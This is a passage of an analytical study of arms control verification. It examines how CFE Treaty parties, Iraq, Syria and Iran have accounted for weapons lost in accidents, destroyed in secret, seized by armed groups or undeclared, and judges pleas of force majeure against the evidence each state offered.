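If a tank burned on 3 March 1993, the army had until 10 March to report the loss. If it reported on the last day, the evidence was due by 8 June.

A state's maximum holding was the ceiling it had accepted, not the number of weapons it owned. The ceilings for all parties together came to 40,000 tanks, according to the OSCE, the European security organisation within which the treaty operated. At 1.5 per cent of the ceilings, accidents could account for at most 600 tanks across the continent. When the former Soviet republics divided the Soviet arsenal in 1992, they allotted Armenia 258 tanks, so Armenia could have attributed only three missing tanks to accidents.

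A state could count tanks lost in accidents toward its required reductions only up to its allowance. Suppose it had 5,000 tanks and a ceiling of 4,000, so that it had to destroy 1,000, and its allowance was 60. If accidents destroyed 100 tanks, it still had to destroy 940 of the remaining 4,900, which left it with 3,960, 40 below its ceiling.

Unlike force majeure, Section IX did not depend on whose fault the accident was. If a crew carelessly set fire to its own tank, the state might be unable to plead force majeure, but the tank still counted as an accidental loss. The cap made this leniency safe, because even a state that invented every accident it reported could hide only 1.5 per cent of its ceiling.

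The time limit was stricter. The seven days ran from the accident, not from its discovery, so an air force that learned of a crash two weeks later had already missed the deadline. But the penalty was mild, as the state lost the credit and had to destroy another aircraft.

The American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol* explains that the clause required documents rather than photographs because many military aircraft crash into the sea, and the negotiators wanted those losses to count. They also applied Section IX provisionally from the day of signature. No other provision gave states credit for weapons lost before the treaty entered into force.

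Accidents continued to affect the yearly declarations after the reductions ended. The U.S. State Department's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) records that Azerbaijan reported receiving five Su-25 combat aircraft during 2009 but added only four to its figures because one had crashed. The report does not object to the subtraction.

### Target drones and rusting tanks

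The same protocol had a second rule for weapons that left no intact wreck. A state could turn combat aircraft into target drones and shoot them down, and had 90 days from its notice to send evidence. As with accidents, an ambiguous case did not count until the parties resolved it. The negotiators could not agree on a right to inspect the shooting, so they limited each state to 200 aircraft. If a drone survived the missile and crashed later, the state could sometimes claim it as an accident under Section IX instead.

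Russia proposed a looser way to meet a separate Soviet promise to dispose of surplus tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery. In a statement annexed to the treaty review's *Final Document of the First Conference* (1996), it said it could leave tanks and armoured vehicles outdoors with their hatches and engine covers open. Before scrapping them, it would invite experts to examine a random sample. Documents alone would be enough only for weapons destroyed before the statement.

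Each method allowed weaker proof than cutting up a tank in front of inspectors. To compensate, the negotiators limited the numbers for accidents and drones, and Russia offered to let experts see some of the rusting tanks. Sampling may be the better model where losses are common, as they will be with worn-out AI chips, because a cap of 1.5 per cent would be too low and investigating every item separately would be too slow.

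### Weapons that nobody declared

None of these rules covered a tank that separatists had driven away. Section IX applied only to "destruction by accident", and a captured tank has not been destroyed. Even a tank destroyed in battle fitted the clause badly, since the American analysis describes the clause as a rule for losses in the "normal course of operations and training".

The problem began when the successor states divided the Soviet arsenal. According to *Accounting for TLE Among the Successor States* (TLE is treaty-limited equipment, the weapons the treaty covered), the departing Russian army left several hundred tanks, armoured vehicles and guns in the Caucasus, many of them old or stripped of parts. Russia listed weapons as transferred to Armenia, but Armenia did not list the same numbers as received and suggested that it would not account for equipment that lacked essential parts.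 Azerbaijan also refused to accept such weapons, and said it could not account for what it had lost in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region inside its borders. Georgia was in a civil war.

The parties took these discrepancies to the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna. The OSCE's *Joint Consultative Group* explains that this body looks into disputes about carrying out the treaty. The group discussed the Armenian figures but could not reconcile them. At the end of the third year of reductions, it stated that Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia were not in compliance.

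The parties were more tactful six months later, at their review conference in May 1996. Without naming any state, they expressed concern that "some States Parties" had serious difficulty complying because of equipment "unaccounted for and uncontrolled within the Treaty". They asked for political solutions as soon as possible and said they were ready to discuss the matter in the Group.

The label came to mean the heavy weapons of separatist forces in Transnistria in Moldova, Abkhazia and South Ossetia in Georgia, and Nagorno-Karabakh in Azerbaijan. A commentary hostile to Moscow, Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Gudauta Base and Unaccounted-For Treaty-Limited Equipment*, says the Russian military armed the separatists in Moldova and Georgia and the Armenian military armed those in Azerbaijan. The Karabakh Armenians also inherited some equipment from a Soviet regiment based in their main town, according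 to EVN Report.

Reliable totals are scarce because inspectors could not enter these areas. Boese's *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue* summarises the best indication, an American compliance report of 1998. The eight former Soviet republics in the treaty had together accepted an obligation to destroy about 2,100 fewer weapons than the Soviet Union would have had to. Unclaimed equipment was a significant part of that shortfall, though not necessarily all of it. The shortfall was almost as large as the entire allowance for accidents across Europe, which was 1.5 per cent of the treaty's ceilings in all five categories, or 2,364 weapons.

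Governments had concealed some of the weapons missing from their declarations. A Russian investigation in 1997 found that Armenia had received 84 tanks, 50 armoured vehicles and 116 artillery pieces that neither Russia nor Armenia had declared. Dunay, in *The CFE Process after the Second Review Conference of the Treaty*, lists the same number of tanks and vehicles but 72 guns, counting only certain types, and writes that Russia supplied them secretly to Armenian troops on occupied Azerbaijani land between 1994 and 1996. Both governments made false declarations, which loss cannot explain because officials on each side had arranged the deliveries.

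### Whose tanks were they?

Azerbaijan wanted the Group to attribute the Karabakh weapons to Armenia. At the second review conference, in 2001, it said that another party had hidden hundreds of pieces of equipment in the occupied territories and that these should count towards that party's ceiling. It did not name the party but clearly meant Armenia.

Armenia replied that the weapons were not uncontrolled but "simply an accounting problem", which the parties could solve once they had established whose account it was. This was a refusal, because to do that the parties would have had to say who governed Nagorno-Karabakh, and Armenia told the conference that it would resist any attempt to settle the region's status by "technical and definitional tricks". It also insisted that each conflict was different, which made it harder for Azerbaijan to form a common front with Georgia and Moldova.

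In May 1997 Georgia's parliament called the equipment "white spots" and refused to negotiate over redistributing the former Soviet quotas until the parties had dealt with it. In 2001 Georgia told the review conference that the separatist governments in Abkhazia and South Ossetia depended completely on these weapons. The 1997 declaration is in the *Final document of the first conference*, held in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

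Moldova blamed Russia directly. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Repudiates Istanbul Commitments in JCG Meetings* reports that Moldova asked the Joint Consultative Group to treat the heavy weapons of Transnistria's army as part of the Russian withdrawal. Russia had promised in 1999 to remove its treaty-limited equipment from Moldova by the end of 2001, and the State Department accepts that it removed or destroyed everything it had declared. But its declaration did not include weapons it had already given to the separatists, so Russia could keep its promise without removing them.

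Russia mostly avoided the subject. It did not respond to the argument over Karabakh in 2001, and Dunay thinks it preferred to handle the matter with each country separately. At the end of 2004 it blocked a letter from the Group that mentioned the equipment, according to Lachowski and Dunay's *Conventional arms control and military confidence building* (2005). Two years later it drafted a decision about the promises it had made on Georgia and Moldova in 1999. In the draft, quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *NATO and GUAM Countries Hold Firm at CFE Treaty Review Conference*, Russia said that the unfulfilled promises depended on settling the conflicts and had "no direct relevance to the CFE Treaty".

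### Did the loss of territory excuse anyone?

Georgia and Moldova had the best case for an excuse, because both had lost territory to revolts, a recognised example of force majeure. Georgian officials could not have entered Abkhazia to count tanks. The two states may not have needed the excuse, since a state's declaration covered only its own holdings, and it is hard to call a tank Georgian if Russia gave it to people fighting Georgia. That argument is weaker if rebels captured the tank from the Georgian army, because Georgia would then have had to account for a tank it was known to have held.

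The State Department certified Georgia and Moldova as compliant for 2010, although the dispute over separatist weapons was still open. It gave no reasons, so the certifications are not a ruling on force majeure, but they suggest that the United States did not blame a government for weapons it could not reach.

Azerbaijan asked to be excused from more than reporting its war losses. Its claim that it could not report them is plausible for tanks abandoned behind enemy lines, although a commander usually knows how many tanks he started with. But it also stopped sending some required notifications and exceeded its ceilings, saying that it could not carry out certain obligations while the conflict continued and part of its territory was occupied. Its declaration for January 2010 showed that it was over its ceilings by more than 160 tanks and about 140 artillery pieces. It told other governments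 that its arms imports fell within its right to prepare its defence.

Nothing made it impossible for Azerbaijan to stop buying guns or to report changes in units it controlled. It could only plead necessity. To do so, it would have had to show that exceeding the limits was the only way to protect itself. In its favour, it declared much of the excess, so the other parties could at least see that breach.

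Russia's conduct in Chechnya is also evidence that a government can count its weapons in wartime. On 19 October 1999, during its second war there, Russia reported how many weapons it had held nine days earlier in the "flank" zone that included Chechnya. By its own figures, it exceeded the agreed limits by 193 tanks and 1,394 armoured vehicles. Dunay warns that information from the war zone was unreliable, partly because the situation kept changing and partly because Russia was reluctant to share it, and inspectors could not safely go there to check. Russia was still able to produce figures within days, even though they put it in breach.

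Armenia denied that the Karabakh weapons were its own to declare, rather than arguing that it was impossible to declare them. If it did control the forces that held them, it could have counted the weapons, and neither force majeure nor necessity would be a natural excuse.

The parties did write a force majeure rule for inspections. A state could not normally refuse an inspection of a declared site, but it could delay one for force majeure, and in 1996 the parties agreed that it must then explain its reasons in writing and in detail. They could have required the same of a state that left weapons out of its declaration. Georgia could then have described what it believed was in Abkhazia and why it could not check, and the other parties would have known where its declaration was incomplete.

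### Why the parties settled for a label

To rule on the excuses, the parties would have had to decide who controlled each territory. If Armenia controlled Nagorno-Karabakh, it had broken the treaty. If the local authorities did, the ruling might have strengthened their claim to be a state. Mediators from Russia, France and the United States were already trying to settle the territory's status elsewhere, and a committee on tank numbers was poorly suited to deciding it before they did.

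A general rule that losing territory excused a state would also have let a government give tanks to a friendly militia and stop counting them. Under the opposite rule, Georgia and Moldova would have been in breach because somebody else had armed their rebels. The parties could have distinguished these cases only by investigating where the weapons came from, and Russia was able to block even a letter that mentioned the weapons.

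Most parties also had little reason to press the issue. The separatists' tanks mattered a great deal to their neighbours but hardly at all to Belgium or Canada, and in 2011 the State Department still considered them of no military significance to NATO. A vague phrase let the less affected parties continue with a treaty under which states had destroyed more than 58,000 weapons and carried out more than 2,500 inspections by the 1996 conference.

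The phrase let Georgia and Moldova declare the weapons they held without seeming to give up their lost regions, and no party had to concede anything about borders. The other parties knew that the published totals were incomplete. The phrase also kept the subject on the agenda, so Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova could raise it at each conference.

But the paragraph that introduced the label set no deadline and required no estimate of how many weapons it covered. A state that claimed a loss under the accident clause had a reason to produce evidence, because any doubt counted against it. Nobody was held to account for doubt about separatists' weapons, so whoever had supplied them gained by saying nothing. In 2020 Armenia's declared totals still left out the Karabakh force's equipment, according to USC Dornsife (2020). Azerbaijan retook the region in 2023, which ended that part of the dispute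 without a decision on who should have declared the weapons.

The parties could have asked each state that claimed a separatist territory, and each state accused of arming it, to file an estimate every December of the tanks there. To avoid ruling on borders, each estimate could have stated that it implied nothing about the territory's ownership or status. The estimates would have differed, and some would have been propaganda. But if Azerbaijan had reported 300 tanks in Karabakh and Armenia none, the Joint Consultative Group could have checked both figures against satellite photographs and the records of the old Soviet regiments.

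## Missing weapons records in Iraq and Syria

After 1991, Iraq said it had destroyed its banned weapons. This was largely true, but it had destroyed them in secret and could not document the amounts. The unanswered questions became part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. When armed groups seized an Iraqi chemical weapons site in 2014, other governments accepted a new Iraqi government's explanation with little objection. Syria gave inspectors a false declaration in 2013. It later blamed an Israeli air strike for the loss of two gas cylinders, but did not provide evidence when inspectors asked for it.

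### What Iraq destroyed in secret

After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 gave Iraq fifteen days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. International inspectors would then supervise their destruction. The duty to declare came from a ceasefire resolution, not a treaty, but it worked much like a treaty's declaration requirement. The United Nations created an inspection body, UNSCOM, to check what Iraq reported.

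Iraq's first declaration left out many of its missiles and all of its biological weapons. In the summer of 1991, its officials secretly blew up, buried or poured away much of what they had not declared. Iraq admitted in March 1992 that it had destroyed missiles and chemical munitions. Until 1995, it denied having made biological weapons. In August of that year, Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq led inspectors to a chicken farm that held hundreds of thousands of pages of records.

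UNSCOM had the most success accounting for Iraq's missiles. The Soviet Union had sold Iraq 819 Scuds, so the total was known from a source outside Iraq. Iraq said it had destroyed 85 missiles on its own, and inspectors identified remains from 83 of their engines, which are large metal parts that survive an explosion. In all, inspectors accounted for 817 of the 819 Scuds.

Anthrax was much harder to account for. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres and destroyed its stock in the summer of 1991. Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in January 2003 that there was no convincing evidence of the destruction. The inspectors could not be sure how much Iraq had made either. Its latest declaration had left out an import of about 650 kilograms of nutrients for growing bacteria, enough to produce some 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax.

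Iraq declared that it had used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000 dropped between 1983 and 1988. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. An UNSCOM inspector had found the document in a safe in 1998, but Iraqi officials took it from her. Iraq claimed a shortage of records while it withheld the document, which it handed over more than four years later.

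Iraq also said that it had lost 550 mustard gas artillery shells shortly after the Gulf War. It argued that nobody needed to account for them because the contents would have decayed long ago. But inspectors had recovered a dozen similar shells at an old storage site, and in 1998 they found that the mustard gas inside was still 94 to 97 per cent pure. A state that says a lost item no longer matters needs evidence for that claim as well as for the loss.

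### Digging for proof

Inspections stopped at the end of 1998 and resumed in November 2002. Iraq then tried to prove that it had destroyed its old weapons by digging up the remains. It said it had blown up 157 R-400 aerial bombs, filled with biological agents, at a range near Aziziyah. UNSCOM had considered part of the site too dangerous to excavate fully. In February and March 2003 Iraqi teams dug there again and found fragments and several complete bombs, two of them still full of liquid. Including earlier finds, UNMOVIC could account for 128 of the 157.

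This was progress, but Blix pointed out that digging could establish only how many bombs Iraq had destroyed at that site. The inspectors also needed to know how many it had made. Accounting for 157 bombs there would settle the matter if Iraq had made only 157, but would leave 43 unexplained if it had made 200.

Iraq also proposed testing the soil where it said it had dumped anthrax, to work out the quantity from what remained. Blix doubted that the results would settle much, even with advanced equipment, because they would be open to interpretation. In February 2003 Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. It could have supplied such a list years earlier, when memories were fresher and the threat of invasion was more distant. The inspectors left in March, before they could make much use of the list.

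The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, judged in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and found no sign that production had resumed. It thought Iraq had also destroyed its biological weapons and probably its remaining bulk agent, but lacked the evidence to document this completely. Although the group controlled the sites and held many of the scientists in custody, it could not reconstruct the figures.

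Investigators did learn why part of Iraq's account of its anthrax had never made sense. Scientists had poured some of the stock onto the ground near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and were too frightened of him to tell the inspectors. Even a perfect soil test at the site Iraq named would therefore have given the wrong total.

Iraq's account was wrong in some details. The *New York Times* reported in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 old chemical shells, rockets and bombs in the years after the invasion. Iraq had made them before 1991 and had not accounted for them. Many were rusted or leaking, and they were not the active arsenal that Washington had described.

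### Why a largely true account was no excuse

If Iraq had pleaded force majeure in 2003 for the quantities it could not document, it would have met part of the test. A complete account was materially impossible, because nobody can measure anthrax that was neutralised and poured away twelve years earlier. The plea would still have failed, because a state cannot invoke force majeure for a situation it helped cause. Iraqi officials had chosen to destroy the weapons without witnesses, breaking the resolution's requirement of supervision.

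The account was mostly true, but that does not help Iraq, because its duty to declare its weapons was separate from its duty to give them up. The Survey Group's findings are a good defence to the charge that Iraq still had an arsenal in 2003, but they do not show that Iraq told the inspectors in 1991 what it had.

A looser rule would also be easy to abuse. A state with 1,000 shells could secretly destroy 900, hide 100, burn the register and declare that everything was gone. Inspectors would find fragments but have no reliable way to count them. A state that had really destroyed all its shells could make the same claim and offer the same evidence, so inspectors could not tell the two apart.

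Later officials cannot restore evidence that their predecessors burned or buried, as Iraqi ministers could not in 2003. But the state can still narrow the gap in its records by handing over the surviving documents, naming the people involved, opening the burial sites and admitting what it does not know. Iraq did much of this only at the last moment. It may have had another motive for delay, since the Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still be armed.

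American and British leaders also erred by often speaking as if Iraq must be hiding whatever the inspectors called "unaccounted for". In February 2003, Blix had warned the Security Council about the 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he added that nobody could exclude the possibility. If a plea of lost records fails, the state has breached its duty to declare, whether or not it still has the material.

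### The seizure of Muthanna

Iraq joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2009 and declared two bunkers at Muthanna, its former main chemical weapons plant, north-west of Baghdad. UN inspectors had destroyed weapons there in the early 1990s and sealed what was left in the bunkers. Bunker 13 held about 2,500 rockets that Iraq had filled with the nerve agent sarin before 1991, and Bunker 41 held contaminated shells and containers. According to The Trench's *Threat posed by Islamic State’s capture of Iraq’s Muthanna CW site*, the weapons were so badly damaged in the 1991 war that nobody had yet been able to dispose of them. An exact count would have meant sending people in among leaking rockets, and distress may excuse an inventory left unfinished because of such danger.

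On 11 June 2014, as the Islamic State group advanced through northern Iraq, armed men seized and looted the site. Iraq (2014) reported the looting to the UN Secretary-General in a letter dated 30 June. The OPCW's Executive Council, the smaller body of member states that supervises its work, met the following week. In *Statement of the Republic of Iraq*, Al-Ali (2014) told the Council that the site's managers had watched through surveillance cameras as the intruders carried off equipment, until somebody disabled the system.

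Iraq was due to present its final destruction plan at that same meeting and to start work by the end of the year. Al-Ali, its ambassador, asked the other members to understand "the inability of Iraq to fulfill its obligations at present time", and said this was not for lack of willingness. He hoped work would resume as soon as the army had secured the site.

Al-Ali did not use the words "force majeure", but his statement covers most of what the plea requires. It describes an armed force that Iraq could not resist, a site outside its control, and work that nobody could do while the enemy held the site. But he also said that "what we feared for has happened", which makes it hard to call the attack unforeseen. Iraq would have had to argue instead that the attack was irresistible, and the other parties could have asked why its army and police had lost control so quickly. There is no sign that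 anyone pressed the point at the OPCW.

The plea also covered the obligation that the seizure prevented Iraq from meeting, which was to destroy the remnants. Iraq could still report where they were and who held them, and it did so. In October Iraq told the Executive Council that it still did not control the bunkers.

By 19 November the army had retaken Muthanna. Iraq (2014) told the Council that engineers were clearing hundreds of explosive devices, that a technical team was assessing the damage, and that a detailed report would follow. It said that the attackers had looted the new destruction facilities but had not entered either bunker. It also described the bunkers' contents as corroded, obsolete equipment that "no longer poses any threat". That was too reassuring, since some of the rockets may still have held sarin, and it is hard to reconcile with Iraq's efforts to destroy them. The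 statement that the attackers had not entered the bunkers was more useful, because inspectors could later check it.

Iraq's two statements give slightly different dates. In July it said that the intruders arrived on the night of 11 June and that staff saw the looting at dawn on the 12th. In November it said that the attack came at dawn on the 11th. Small inconsistencies like this are normal in a retreat, and they matter less here because Iraq was not relying on its word alone. It was widely known that the Islamic State group had overrun the area.

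Other governments showed little concern. The US State Department said in June 2014 that the site held nothing of military value and that moving the material safely would be very difficult, if not impossible. In March 2018, more than three years after the army had recovered the site, the OPCW congratulated Iraq on finishing the destruction. Applying the Italian ruling strictly would mean asking whether a diligent administration needed that long, although Iraq was fighting the Islamic State group for most of that time and had to replace what the looters took.

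Iraq's conduct only partly explains why other states accepted its plea. The remnants were nearly useless as weapons, Iraq had no obvious reason to fake their loss, and its critics were fighting on the same side. Iraq's nineteen-day delay in sending the letter might have seemed very long if the bunkers had held 2,500 usable rockets. But Iraq gave the other parties little reason for suspicion, because it told them within weeks, said exactly what it could not do, promised to resume, and reported again when the facts changed. No court ruled on the plea, so Muthanna is an example of states accepting an excuse in practice rather than a legal precedent.

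### Syria's 26 outstanding issues

Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) puts the death toll at an estimated 1,400. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared a stockpile, and other countries helped remove the chemicals in 2014 and destroy them. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

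The OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team in 2014 to resolve doubts about Syria's declaration. Inspectors have since raised 26 "outstanding issues", of which Syria has resolved seven, according to the February edition of the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 concern potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria either did not declare or did not allow inspectors to verify.

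Syria did offer explanations, but the inspectors often found them inadequate. In 2016 the OPCW's Director-General judged many of them scientifically or technically implausible. Syria said that chemical weapons had never been made or loaded at one production facility. The inspectors had evidence that nerve agent had been produced or put into munitions there, and they asked Syria to declare the types and amounts. In 2018 they detected a controlled chemical at a research centre in Barzah, and for years afterwards the OPCW reported that Syria had not explained it well enough to close the matter. In 2020 they found undiluted chemical warfare agent in large storage containers at another declared site, which suggested unreported production.

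Neither the February report nor the May edition of the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records Assad's government blaming burned or looted files, as a government in a civil war might well have done. Both describe "gaps, discrepancies, and inconsistencies" that the inspectors themselves uncovered. The government mostly denied that anything was missing, rather than arguing that it could not find it. It repeatedly claimed that it had no active chemical weapons programme after 2014, according to a British diplomat quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*.

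According to al-bab's *Syria falls silent over claim that Israel destroyed evidence*, by the autumn of 2021 Syria had accepted that its first declaration was incomplete and had amended it 17 times after discoveries by the assessment team. These amendments count less in Syria's favour than corrections usually would, because most of them followed what inspectors had already found. A state that had really lost its records could be expected to volunteer some damaging information before inspectors found it.

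Syria also delayed the process. The OPCW proposed talks in Damascus for May 2021. Syria did not reply until August, when it suggested October, and it then refused a visa to one member of the team who had visited many times before. The inspectors offered to meet in The Hague instead, and Syria asked them to pay for its delegation's flights and hotels. This conduct was unrelated to lost records, but it makes any later claim of impossibility harder to believe.

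### Two cylinders and an Israeli air strike

Assad's government came closest to pleading force majeure in July 2021. The OPCW was investigating a 2018 chlorine attack on the town of Douma, and its inspectors wanted to take two gas cylinders, which were central evidence, to The Hague for forensic tests. Syria refused. As a compromise, the cylinders went into sealed containers in Syria, and the inspectors told the authorities not to move them without written consent.

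Syria then told the OPCW in a one-page note that an Israeli air strike on 8 June had destroyed both cylinders. The strike had hit a site called Nasiriyah 1, about 60 kilometres from where the cylinders were supposed to be. The OPCW quickly asked for documentary evidence. It wrote again on 25 August and 13 September but had received no answer by October, al-bab reports.

Israel has often bombed Syrian military sites, so the strike may well have happened as Syria described. An air strike by another state is a clear example of an irresistible force. But the strike could have hit the cylinders only if somebody had moved them, against instructions, to a military site that was an obvious target. Syria had therefore contributed to the loss even if its note was entirely true, just as Iraq had when it destroyed its weapons without witnesses.

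The note also came a month after the strike and contained nothing that inspectors could check. Steel cylinders leave wreckage when they are bombed. Syria could have photographed it, kept fragments, produced the order to move the containers and let inspectors visit the crater. The lack of such evidence does not prove that the cylinders survived, but it left the OPCW with no reason to accept that they had been destroyed.

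The loss did less harm than it might have because inspectors had already examined the cylinders. An earlier inspection cannot replace a missing object, but it limits what a state can gain from the loss. In January 2023, the OPCW's investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped the cylinders.

### Testing a claim of loss at a scrapyard

After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government began to cooperate. In August 2025, former Syrian weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo that might count as chemical weapons. The inspectors had to wait until the area was safe enough to visit. When they arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and more than a dozen large storage containers at the same place were empty.

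The officials with them first said that they did not know where the cylinders were. On 28 January the authorities said that somebody had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The February report shows how the inspectors tested this:

1. They sent Syria a formal note about the disappearance the same day.
2. They took eight samples from the emptied containers, in case residues could show what had been inside.
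3. They went to the scrapyard on 29 January and saw pieces that "may have been part of gas cylinders".
4. They shared the note with all the member states on 4 February, while Syria's own investigation was still open.
5. They held three more interviews with the former experts in February.

The scrapyard visit gave the story only limited support. Thirty-six days had passed since the reported removal, long enough for a dealer to melt or sell most of the steel. The fragments might also have come from other cylinders, which are common in scrapyards. To link them to these 75 cylinders, inspectors would need more specific evidence, such as serial numbers, paint, valves or traces of a chemical. They could also check the quantity. If each empty cylinder weighed 60 kilograms, the yard should have received about 4.5 tonnes of steel, which the dealer's receipts or the lorry driver's account might confirm.

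Cut steel can show that a cylinder no longer exists, but not what it contained, or whether the chlorine or other chemical had leaked or somebody had moved it to another container first. The samples therefore matter as much as the scrap. On 24 May the OPCW was still waiting for the results of samples taken in the Damascus and Aleppo areas in January.

The army had meanwhile opened an investigation, which was still under way, and OPCW inspectors had received its preliminary findings through Syria's monthly reports. Inspectors can compare a written account containing names and dates with the fragments and interviews, although a government investigating its own soldiers is not independent.

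Syria would still have trouble excusing the loss under Article 23. The OPCW had reminded Syria in writing on 10 December 2025 to preserve declared and suspected weapons sites, and the cylinders were removed two weeks later. If soldiers took them, their acts count as the state's. If thieves did, the other parties could ask why nobody was guarding a site that inspectors had been planning to visit since August. Syria's best argument is that its army was barely a year old and had more than a hundred suspected sites to guard. That might explain the lapse, though it is closer to difficulty than to impossibility.

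Still, the new government handled the loss far better than Assad's had in 2021. It took the inspectors to the site, changed its account within a day, gave a date and named a scrapyard, and let them look. The evidence was thin in both cases, but in 2026 the inspectors could keep investigating.

### The boxes and bombs of 2026

The new government also produced the kind of evidence that inspectors had lacked for over a decade. On 15 January 2026 it handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents, and on 4 March three more with over 7,500 pages. By June, Syria's ambassador to the United Nations put the total at more than 60,000 pages, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Jeles (2026), in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, reports that in October the director of a centre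 that documents chemical attacks spoke of about 100,000 documents. Because one figure counts pages and the other counts documents, they do not show how fast the collection grew. The director said that the documents cover how the programme made, stored and moved its chemicals, and who worked on it. If Assad's government had ever pleaded that its records no longer existed, these documents would have been evidence against that plea.

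The regional war that began with American and Israeli attacks on Iran interrupted the work. Inspectors left Syria on 17 March and returned to the field in early May. Within weeks they had found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at sites in the northern coastal and central areas, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands more pages of documents. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the bombs matched those used in attacks at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and that the rockets were of the type fired at Ghouta.

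Syria amended its declaration on 15 June. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that Syria had added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two storage facilities for the new finds (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In August inspectors confirmed that the inventories matched the recent declarations and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. They had not verified the destruction of any Syrian chemical munitions since 2014.

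Ibrahim (2026) reports in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* that in November an OPCW team also identified what it believed to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. On 23 November Syria's emergency minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta (2026) in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*. Both accounts come from Syria's state news agency, which has an interest in reporting good news, but the Director-General confirmed the figure for the bombs.

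The British diplomat said the discoveries disproved Assad's claim to have had no active programme after 2014. They prove that either the 2013 declaration was false or Syria later failed to declare new weapons. They are less conclusive about production, because the American delegate described the bombs and rockets now being destroyed as empty, and an old casing does not show when it was last filled. The link to the bombs dropped in 2017 is stronger evidence, because it suggests that Syria was using this type of weapon three years after it had supposedly given everything up.

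Russia's delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself, and asked for a depoliticised check of the finds. In September Russia argued that the parties could have closed the file much earlier if the inspectors had acted in good faith. That argument is difficult to reconcile with the fact that the inspectors had said for years that munitions were missing, and found some in the ground when a government let them look.

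### A new government with the old obligations

The OPCW has pointed out that Syria's obligations continue whatever government it has, because the party to the convention is the state. Syria therefore remains responsible for accounting for these weapons, even though President Ahmed al-Sharaa's government did not hide them and many of the people who did are gone. For the same reason, if Syria pleads force majeure because Assad's officials concealed the weapons, their concealment counts as Syria's own conduct, and the exclusion for a state's own contribution applies.

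Some of the gap has other causes. After Assad fell, Israel bombed Syrian weapons sites, and its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said that it had attacked "the residual chemical weapons capabilities". Attackers rarely make such admissions, and this one gives Syria much better evidence than the one-page note of 2021, but it doesn't establish how much was destroyed. To calculate that, officials would need to know what each site held before the bombing. They can't rely on the false declaration for that, though the boxes may help.

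Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told *Arms Control Today* that he did not believe Syria would ever have a "100-percent accurate declaration", partly because of the Israeli strikes and the regional war. His statement is close to a declaration with a stated gap, but it would be more useful if Syria listed each site it thinks Israel hit, what the documents suggest was there, and how certain it is.

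The other parties rewarded Syria's cooperation without deciding whether it had an excuse. In 2021 they had suspended its right to vote and hold office in the OPCW until it resolved every outstanding issue. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) instead let the Executive Council decide whether to restore these rights, and allowed it to take into account "any progress made". The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026. Nineteen issues were still open ten days earlier, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, and Syria must still resolve them.

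This seems a sensible answer to a problem that the rules on force majeure handle badly. Those rules either excuse a breach or do not, and they mostly do not excuse Syria's. By separating the penalty from the obligation, the parties could treat a helpful government better than an obstructive one while the declaration remained incomplete. Others bear part of the cost, since contributors to a trust fund are paying for the missions. Abdulghany cites an OPCW estimate of about 12.3 million euros in additional needs for 2027.

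Security Council members still disagree about when to close the matter. In June, China told the Council to do so quickly so that Syria could spend its resources on reconstruction. France said that the finds were only beginning to reveal what Assad had hidden. In May, the OPCW had information about more than 100 suspected locations beyond the 26 that Syria had declared, and its inspectors had visited just over 20 places since March 2025. Given those numbers, France is probably right, and Syria will have to amend its declaration again.

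## Iran's uranium after the attacks of 2025 and 2026

Iran has given inspectors no declaration about the uranium at the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, whereas Syria gave them a false one. Iran argues that no state could carry out normal safeguards under repeated attack, and the IAEA replies that Iran still owes it a report. Iran has a good excuse for keeping inspectors out of some bombed sites for some of the time, but a weak one for not reporting what it knows.

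### The duty to send a special report

Iran is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, so it must accept IAEA safeguards. Under its safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, it must normally give the IAEA accounting reports on its nuclear material and design information for each facility, and let inspectors check both.

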